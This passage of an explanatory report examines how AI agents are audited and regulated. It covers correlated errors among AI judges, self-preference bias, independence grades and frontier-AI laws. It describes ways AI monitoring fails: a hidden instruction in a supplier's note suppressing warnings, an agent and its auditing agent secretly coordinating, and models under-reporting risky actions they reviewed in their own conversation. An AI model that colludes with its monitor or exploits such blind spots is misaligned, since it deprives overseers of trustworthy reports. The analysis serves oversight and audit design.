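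If all 17 were real violations and the department's one case was among them, the department caught about 6%. Some of the 17 may turn out to be harmless, but even if only five were real, including the department's case, it caught 20%. One company can have several problems, so the 17 may have come from fewer than 17 of the 32 companies. The figures also can't give a violation rate for the city, because the 32 came from lists of employers that had posted a bias audit, which excluded any employer that ignored the law completely.

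The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The test calls worked like seeded violations, and they show that the low number of complaints is almost no evidence that employers were complying. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department had not checked whether its complaint system was picking up these cases.

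The Comptroller measured operating effectiveness, meaning how well the department enforced the law. This is different from measuring whether the law has made hiring fairer, which would require comparable data on hiring with and without the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defense because its methods could detect so little. It also said that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including clearer instructions for complaints and stronger reviews of bias audits. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff and was enforcing its laws more aggressively in general. But the department declined to study why it gets so few complaints or to investigate all 17 potential violations that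 the Comptroller had found, so nobody will know how many were real unless someone else investigates them.

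## When the auditor relies on AI

To count violations, someone has to read the records and decide whether the agent broke a rule, but agents now produce more text than people can read. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analyse a test by CRUX, an initiative that evaluates AI agents. In the test, one agent worked on a machine-learning research project and delegated parts of it to other agents. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens (word fragments), or roughly ten million words, which would take one person about four months to read full-time.

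Auditors therefore have AI models do much of the reading, as the METR and Redwood investigators did at OpenAI. These models make mistakes. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, wrote for financial auditors, lists invented facts, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. In one of its examples, an auditor asks an AI tool to rate each of a company's controls separately and then combine the ratings. The tool may overlook a weakness that several controls share, and so overstate how well they work together.

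An auditor can measure how often an AI reader makes mistakes and allow for them. This is harder when the AI reader makes mistakes on the same cases as the agent being audited. If an instruction hidden in a supplier's note fools the agent, it may also fool an AI reader that runs on the same model.

### How often two reviewers miss the same fault

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula for this. In it, *p*A is the probability that the agent misses a fault, and *p*B is the probability that the AI auditor misses it. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both miss exactly the same faults.

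probability that both miss = *p*A*p*B + ρ√(*p*A(1 − *p*A)*p*B(1 − *p*B))

The first term is the probability that two unrelated reviewers both miss a fault, and the second is the extra risk when reviewers tend to fail together. The results below assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults.

| Correlation ρ | Faults that both miss | Share of the agent's missed faults that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
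| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.44 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The auditor is equally accurate in all three rows, so it would detect 90% of ordinary seeded violations in each, whatever the value of ρ. To estimate ρ, a tester has to include faults that the agent itself missed.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one would expect. If *n* reviewers are equally accurate and each pair has correlation ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

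effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine reviewers with a correlation (ρ) of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers can't raise this effective number above 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 here.

The figure of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven companies. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent votes. The correlation was 0.44 on another task, choosing the better of two answers.

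On the sentence pairs, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy as the models would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent votes on this and two similar tasks, although people also set the right answers, which biases the result in their favor.

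Reading an agent's records for violations differs from classifying sentences, so the correlation there could be higher or lower. The effective number also doesn't determine how many faults a large panel would miss. Suppose again that each reviewer misses 10% of faults and that ρ is 0.44. If there are faults that every reviewer of a certain type misses, a panel of nine could miss as many as 4.6% of all faults. If faults differ only in difficulty, the figure could be 0.9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that both patterns fit the same data on pairs of reviewers, so a tester needs panels of at least three to tell them apart.

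### Errors shared across vendors

Using a model from another company, the obvious remedy, made little difference in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between two from different companies. The most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Other studies also find that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%,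 below the best single model's 90.5%. An auditor can't simply replace the panel with the best model, because identifying it requires cases with known answers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 openly available models, partly by training simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

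This is because changing vendors can reduce the correlation, ρ, but does not by itself lower the formula's first term, which depends on how accurate the two reviewers are. Suppose the agent misses 10% of faults. An auditor from the same family that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.36, leaves 4.2% of faults undetected. An auditor from another family that misses 15%, with a correlation of 0.26, leaves slightly more, 4.3%.

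### Do AI judges favour their own family?

A reviewer that uses the same model as the auditee might also judge the auditee too favorably. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions that doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

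The study always compares rankings of the same answer, so a model doesn't look biased merely for writing good answers. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the gap slightly, to 1.15 places in the part of the study that tested this, so hiding the author's name offers little protection. The models may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the study can't establish whose rankings were closer to the truth.

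*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided that problem by using tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that passes certain tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say that failed code had passed a test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. It was also the most accurate judge of code overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a model that is usually right can still have a serious weakness in judging its own failures.

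This apparent favouritism may arise because a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code misunderstands it in the same way when it marks the code. The effect for an auditor is the same, because the model misses the fault both times. The bias was weaker on another set of tasks that tested whether a text followed simple instructions, such as using no commas. Most judges favoured their own work there, but only two did so clearly more than chance would explain.

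The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models, and no judge saw its own answers. Answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from judges of other families. Much of the effect was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety that is closer to an auditor's work, Claude, Gemini and GPT judges were modestly less likely to rate an answer unacceptable when it came from their own family.

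*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no bias toward a judge's own answers when AI judges marked against a detailed list of criteria. On average, GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Claude gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. The detailed criteria may have helped, but they don't reliably prevent the bias. Ansari and colleagues found about the same bias with and without criteria, and Pombal and colleagues found it even when the criteria were fully objective.

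How an auditor presents the evidence also matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found that models were less likely to report a risky action when they reviewed it in the conversation that produced it than when they reviewed it in a new one. Telling a model that an action was its own did not by itself have this effect. Starting a new conversation for each review takes almost no effort, so every auditor should do it. A company that tests its monitor only on stored examples will also overestimate how well the monitor reviews its own ongoing work.

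### Three grades of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every audit of an AI agent publish three grades from 0 to 3, instead of simply calling itself independent.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and agent share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review themselves | The same model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent |
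| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the company hosting the records, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud provider | A provider that invents records before anyone seals them |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware |

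If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades, so an auditor appointed by a regulator would get a 0 if it ran the company's own model on the agent's own account of events.

Neither a seal nor a high evidence grade shows that a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a system that recorded hashes of web pages. It stopped at its limit of about 8 megabytes on 74 pages, so those hashes were correct but probably covered only part of each page. They want every important record to include a statement of what it covers and what it leaves out.

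#### Three audits of a purchasing agent

The paper's main example is an imaginary agent that compares a company's orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags any that don't match. The paper compares three ways of auditing the agent.

- In the self-attested audit, the agent writes a monthly report on its own checks. The grades are 0, 0 and 0.
- In the internal audit, the company's audit team has a second agent repeat the checks. It uses the same model family and tools, and reads ordinary logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is still 0.
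- In the external audit, an outside firm uses another vendor's model, along with a fixed program that matches the documents. Secure hardware protects the records. The grades are 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2.

They then calculate the chance that each audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed.

| Fault | Self-attested | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in a supplier's note suppresses a warning | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
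| A duplicate invoice has different payment details | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log afterwards | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these probabilities from assumed numbers, not measurements, and they warn against quoting the results as detection rates for a real system. To get the 5.9%, for example, they assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, so it catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what its agent catches. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. With a less generous assumption about the outside firm's models, two of the external audit's figures fall from 77.3% to 45.8%.

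Some of the zeros are assumptions too. The calculation gives self-review no credit and treats the last two faults as leaving no usable trace in ordinary logs. It also leaves out anything the people on the internal team might find themselves. An experienced accountant who phones a supplier about an odd invoice could do far better than 5.9%. Still, the example shows that a company can pay for a second team and a second agent and learn very little if both agents have the same blind spots and the operator can rewrite the log.

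#### Is the lowest grade a fair summary?

Using the lowest grade as the overall grade makes sense if someone is trying to get a good audit result dishonestly, because they need to defeat only the weakest part. But it assumes that a 2 for who controls the auditor is equivalent to a 2 for shared components, which nobody has shown. The grades only rank the options on each scale. If someone split grade 1 for shared components into two steps, an old 2 would become a 3. An audit with a 2 for shared components and 3s on the other two scales would then rise from 2 to 3 overall, even though the audit itself hadn't changed.

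Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this objection, and their calculations show that it matters. An internal team with different models and very secure records (graded 1, 3 and 3) gets an overall grade of 1 and has a 51.6% chance of catching the fault it is worst at catching. An audit graded 2 on all three measures gets a higher overall grade, but its chance is only 45.8%. Another audit with an overall grade of 1 has no chance at all, because it relies on logs that the operator can rewrite.

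Averaging the three grades would be worse than using the lowest. Across the 64 possible combinations, the average makes an audit look stronger than the calculation supports in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. An average also lets an impressive appointment make up for worthless evidence. The lowest grade is probably most useful as a warning. A 0 is a good reason to distrust a favourable audit, but a regulator shouldn't require "at least a 2" until someone has planted faults in real agents and measured how many each kind of audit catches. Until then, readers need to see all three grades.

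### What an auditor can do about it

An auditor that uses AI should put accuracy first, then choose a model from a different vendor if it is about as accurate. Using models from several vendors is better still, because a committee dilutes each model's preference for its own work. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of models from five families reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

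Fixed programs are a better remedy where they can do the job. A program that compares an invoice number with an order number doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and anyone can rerun it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends simple methods for searching transcripts, such as counting messages and looking for error messages or words like "hack". In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), by Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, AI judges handle only the steps that need judgement, and ordinary code adds up the scores and applies the rules. But a program finds only what its author thought to look for, and it will repeat the agent's mistake if both read the same incomplete data.

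For the rest, people have to recheck a sample. Rechecking only the cases on which the AI reviewers disagree would miss every error the reviewers share. Gorbett and colleagues suggest an easy way to find some of these errors, which is to ask each model about both a claim and its opposite. If two models accept both "an engineer approved this deletion" and "no engineer approved this deletion", they share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. This method exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared. It can't expose the others, in which both models consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

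The sample must therefore include a random selection of the cases that all the AI reviewers labeled harmless. Suppose the AI reviewers clear 10,000 transcripts, and people reread 300 of these and find no violations. By the rule of three, up to about 100 of the cleared transcripts could still contain a violation, and more if the readers overlook some. The readers should also judge each transcript before they see the AI's label, since people tend to defer to a computer's answer. Pilditch and colleagues' software makes rereading quicker by linking each of the AI's labels to the passage it describes.

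People don't always agree either. Goldfarb and colleagues, who work for or with Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges, had two experts rate the sources in AI-written news answers. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83 on one measure and 0.69 on the other. Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system complies with a rule. When experts agree less than that, the auditor probably needs a clearer rule more than a better AI judge.

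Finally, a named person should sign the audit opinion. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence and suggest what to investigate, but only a person with the authority to withhold the opinion could issue it. British financial auditors already work under a similar principle. In Board Agenda's *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* (2026), the FRC's Mark Babington says that "it is people – the firms and responsible individuals – who are accountable".

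A signature doesn't uncover faults, but it gives someone a reason to ask how many the AI missed. That reason isn't always enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that when the FRC reviewed Britain's six largest audit firms in 2025, it found that none formally monitored how its automated tools affected the quality of its audits, even though the people signing those audits were accountable for them. Before signing an AI-assisted audit, the responsible person should at least have the AI reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates, the results of the human rechecks and a list of the components that the reviewer shares with the auditee. Someone who signs after reading only the AI's summary is much like the programmers who approved Claude Code's commands without reading them.

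## What happens after an audit: required responses, laws and voluntary commitments

An accurate audit doesn't fix anything by itself. Suppose an auditor finds that the imaginary firm's database agent makes forbidden deletions in 3% of its jobs. The firm's customers are no safer until somebody changes the agent or its controls, and nobody can be sure the change works without testing it.

By a fixed date, the firm has to either accept the audit finding or explain why it is wrong. Without a deadline, the firm can keep studying the problem until it replaces the model and the finding no longer applies. If the firm accepts the finding, a named manager has to fix the fault or take responsibility for leaving it unfixed. The auditor then has to check the repair, because it can fail or stop working later, as Microsoft's repair of Copilot Studio's logging partly did.

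A re-check also needs about 100 jobs without a failure just to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate has fallen below 3% (the rule of three). The jobs should be new, since a firm that knows which jobs failed can fix those without fixing the underlying fault.

The firm also needs a reason to do all this. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator might otherwise close them. The threat of publicity can also work. When the PCAOB criticises an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps that part of its inspection report private for 12 months, then publishes it only if the firm hasn't dealt with the criticism.

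### Do companies act on outside findings?

The largest attempt to answer this is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on leading AI models between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of the reports' 1,120 findings as adverse, meaning that the findings rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a safety hazard of the kind that developers' own safety frameworks describe.

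The researchers then looked for company responses to 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. It also had to be proportionate, and the company had to document it publicly and link it explicitly to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the findings (86%).

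The researchers also looked for effects on government policy. They documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies did not necessarily ignore the 154 serious problems in these figures. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, as Microsoft reportedly did with the gap in Copilot's logs. It may announce the fix without crediting the outsider who found the fault, or keep quiet because the details would help attackers. It may have found the same fault itself, or replaced the model before anyone asked. All of these would count as no response. The public evidence would look the same if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, which would leave only 43% of the significant findings unfixed.

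The figures could also overstate how well companies respond to findings. The other 25 findings have documented responses, but those responses may not have worked. The study covers only published findings, and an evaluator who depends on a developer for access may leave out the most awkward ones.

The result is stronger evidence that repairs are hard to verify than that companies are negligent. For most significant findings, an outsider can't tell whether a company quietly fixed the problem or did nothing. Brundage and colleagues add that companies often update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess the risk, so even the person who found a fault may be unable to check whether it is gone.

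Companies could solve much of this with little effort by publishing one line for each finding, giving the date they accepted or disputed it, the date they fixed it and who tested the fix. They could withhold technical details until attackers could no longer use them. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and call for formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. They claim only that such procedures could make companies respond more consistently, and their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

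### What current rules require

Three American states and the EU have passed laws governing the most capable AI models. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the duties of these large developers with the commitments in the voluntary White House accord.

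| Rule | Auditee | Standard | Who chooses the auditor | What the public sees | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | None, as it requires no audit | The company's own safety framework | The company, if it wants one | The framework and a report on each new model | A penalty of up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None, as it requires no audit | The company's own safety framework | The company, if it wants one | The framework and a report on each new model | A penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
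| Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Every large developer, each year | The law's requirements, including the company's own framework | The company | A summary of the audit and a redacted copy | The same penalties as in New York, but no duty to fix the fault |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | The Act, and the company's framework under the code | The company, though the European Commission can appoint its own experts | Little, since the main reports go to the EU's AI Office | Demands for changes, restrictions on the model, and fines |
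| White House accord, signed September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Internal standards that the companies still have to set | The company | No stated duty to publish the audit | A board committee should ensure a fix, with no penalty if it doesn't |

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three state laws, confirms that neither California nor New York requires an audit. Both states make large developers describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but a company could comply by describing a very modest arrangement.

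Singer and colleagues explain that California designed SB 53 to produce evidence for later policy and to give public bodies some power to verify what companies say. They also think the state needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk ratings shows the law's limits. A watchdog group could tell from published documents that the ratings were missing, but only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and no auditor had to check whether OpenAI had made the ratings without publishing them.

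New York relies on companies in much the same way. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law may become more demanding in practice, though. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. The office could therefore ask companies for better evidence without a new law, as long as it stays within the powers the Act gives it.

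### An audit under the Illinois law

Illinois was the third state to regulate these developers and the first to require independent audits of them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have relevant expertise and can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

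Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for dangerous hacking abilities before staff use any new model widely. In 2028 its auditor discovers that the company skipped the test for two of nine models. The law then leads to the following steps:

1. The auditor's report describes the two omissions if they are material, explains why they happened and recommends improvements.
2. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.
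3. The attorney general can sue the company for breaking its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and nobody else can sue under the Act.
4. The company hires an auditor again the next year, possibly a different one.

The Act doesn't require the company to follow the recommendations, run the two missing tests or let the auditor back in before the next annual audit. The next auditor would presumably notice if the company were still skipping tests, but the Act doesn't require a list of last year's faults and whether the company fixed them. A company that releases a new model every few months could also release several between audits.

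The $1 million penalty is a weak incentive because it is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need an audit. A published report of skipped safety tests might cost the company more in lost customers, and an employee who knows about other omissions has legal protection for reporting them. Still, a company that values a fast release at more than $1 million could treat the fine as a business expense.

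The company could also respond by changing the promise. It may amend its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must still cover dangerous abilities, but the company could promise fewer or later tests. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. An auditor should therefore list the promises a company has weakened since the last audit as well as those it has broken.

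Redactions may make enforcement harder. The company can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, even from the copy that officials can request. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, but the attorney general may still have less information about the fault than the auditor had when deciding whether to sue.

Even with these gaps, the Act improves on self-attestation. A company that skips a test has to expect that someone with access to its records will document the omission and that the state will receive at least part of that account. A later amendment could add deadlines for repairs and re-checks without changing the rest of the Act.

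### The EU's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

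Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU Act with the California and New York laws, as rules under which companies mainly assess and disclose their own risks. This is a fair description of companies' routine duties, but the EU has much more power than either state over a company that performs them badly. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine a company that refuses.

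The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also run the re-check that Illinois left out. But unlike Illinois, the EU doesn't require regular audits of the whole company. The Act doesn't require the Commission to inspect every developer each year, so the Commission first has to suspect that something is wrong.

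### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred promises to laws. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI.

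*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The board committee should ensure that the company fixes any problems, and the internal team should check that it has.

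On paper, the accord includes a duty to fix faults, which the Illinois law lacks. But it creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. If a board committee decides a fault is tolerable, the accord gives no official the power to overrule it.

The companies set dates for these promises at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan lists them:

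- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee.

Nobody can judge yet whether the companies will keep to these dates. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract in December for a small piece of work that finishes in 2028. The minimum standards are due a month after the hiring deadline, so an auditor might start work before the company has decided what counts as passing. The companies have also not committed to giving auditors any particular depth of access, although this determines how much assurance an audit can give.

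The standards will need careful wording. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor can't check this until somebody defines "unexpected". If the company can decide after an incident what behaviour it had expected, no record could contradict its claim. A usable standard would list the systems each agent may reach and treat access to any other system as a violation.

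### Proposals in Congress and in the industry

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in mid-September that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill then before the House that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. The bill would also have outside evaluators work inside the companies while they develop their models, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. OpenAI had backed state laws before but never a federal requirement of this kind, though supporting parts of a bill commits a company to very little.

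A federal law could also replace the Illinois audits. Illinois lets developers comply by following equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules include independent audits at least as strict as its own. Congress could still override the state law by other means.

People disagree more about what should follow a bad audit result than about whether outsiders should conduct audits. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three proposals from mid-2026. One is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House. The others are policy papers from Anthropic and OpenAI. All three involve CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards.

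| Question | House discussion draft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would CAISI set? | The level of safety that models must reach | The level of safety that models must reach | Only the method for audits |
| Who would check? | Private verifiers with a CAISI licence | Qualified outside evaluators, with safeguards against shopping for a lenient one | An auditor that the developer hires |
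| What could follow a bad result? | Attorneys general could ask a court to stop the model or seek penalties | The government could block or deter its release | The government could give advice |

Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, ranks OpenAI's proposal as the weakest. Fathom's preference for a fixed level of safety is reasonable, because even an excellent method for measuring risk doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. But an advantage of OpenAI's approach is that the government wouldn't have to set safety levels before experts agree on them. A level set too early could be too strict or too lenient, and companies might do only enough to meet it.

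The industry is also discussing a standards body of its own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would test advanced models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. By mid-September, according to Rubio-Licht, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release. The White House accord then committed its signatories to meet regularly and develop standards, which is a much smaller step than creating a testing body.

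FINRA is a helpful comparison because it can fine brokers and expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body without similar powers could publish good standards but couldn't make a member delay a release. One without government supervision would have to discipline the companies that pay for it.

Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals have the necessary skill and a strong motive to find faults. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems. But a company might exaggerate a competitor's faults, or go easy on a competitor that will soon test the company's own model. It would be safer to have rivals find the faults and someone else judge how serious they are.

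### Voluntary audits

The best argument for voluntary audits is speed. Auditors working under the White House accord could begin in January 2027, a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois. Companies and auditors can also change a voluntary procedure in a week if it proves useless, and lawmakers would learn from the attempt before writing rules that are hard to change.

The weakness of voluntary commitments is that a company can drop them when an audit becomes expensive. Few significant findings have a publicly documented response, so there is little reason for confidence so far. Supporters would need to show that companies fix faults even when it costs them money. It would be persuasive if a company delayed a profitable release because its auditor objected, and published the objection. A record of every significant finding from a year of audits, including how many the auditor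 had re-tested, would also be persuasive. A list of contracts with respected audit firms would not show that companies fix the faults those firms find.

### Licensed private verifiers

Under the system Fathom supports, the government would set the required level of safety, and licensed private organisations would test whether models reach it. This could combine public authority with expertise that governments find hard to hire. Verifiers would test models directly instead of only checking whether a company had followed its own procedures. Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser harms, where companies might take part to win customers, get insurance or reduce legal uncertainty.

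US states have started laying the groundwork for third-party audits. Virginia ordered a study of licensing in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of the bills, describes two new measures in California. SB 813 calls for a state agency to bring together experts and interested parties to write standards for verifiers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits.

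Customers can use a register to see who is auditing, but not how well. Gujarat licensed its pollution auditors for years while they reported false readings, and competition could worsen this problem if companies choose the verifier most likely to pass them. Supporters would need to show that two verifiers who examine the same model separately reach similar conclusions, that verifiers find faults the licensing agency has planted, and that those who repeatedly miss such faults lose their licences.

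### Government testing

A government can test models against secret intelligence about weapons or cyberattacks, compare rival companies' models in the same way, and use the law if a company refuses to cooperate. It doesn't depend on fees from developers, although it may have other reasons to want a favorable result.

The American government's testing is hard to assess because so little of it is public. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and would share details only with companies that might take part. Participation is voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews such important technology, and that Congress needs to see the framework while working on its own rules.

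Some secrecy is justified. A published list of test questions about biological weapons would help people who want to build them, and would let companies train their models to pass. But if the tests are secret and every model passes, outsiders can't tell whether any testing took place. The government could publish the number of models it has tested, the kinds of risk it looked for, its rule for deciding that a risk is too high, and how many developers changed or delayed a model as a result. An inspector from outside the testing agency could read the rest.

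### Could audits make things worse?

Critics worry that auditors will merely confirm that documents exist and that companies will use the result as advertising. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes standards for measurement, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the harms that matter most to people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

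Suppose half of all developers are careful, and an audit passes 95% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones. Learning that a developer passed should raise a customer's estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 54%. If the customer treats the pass as proof and gives the developer's agent access to its bank account, the audit has made the customer less safe. A pass would be more informative if the audit passed only 20% of careless developers, because the estimate should then rise to 83%.

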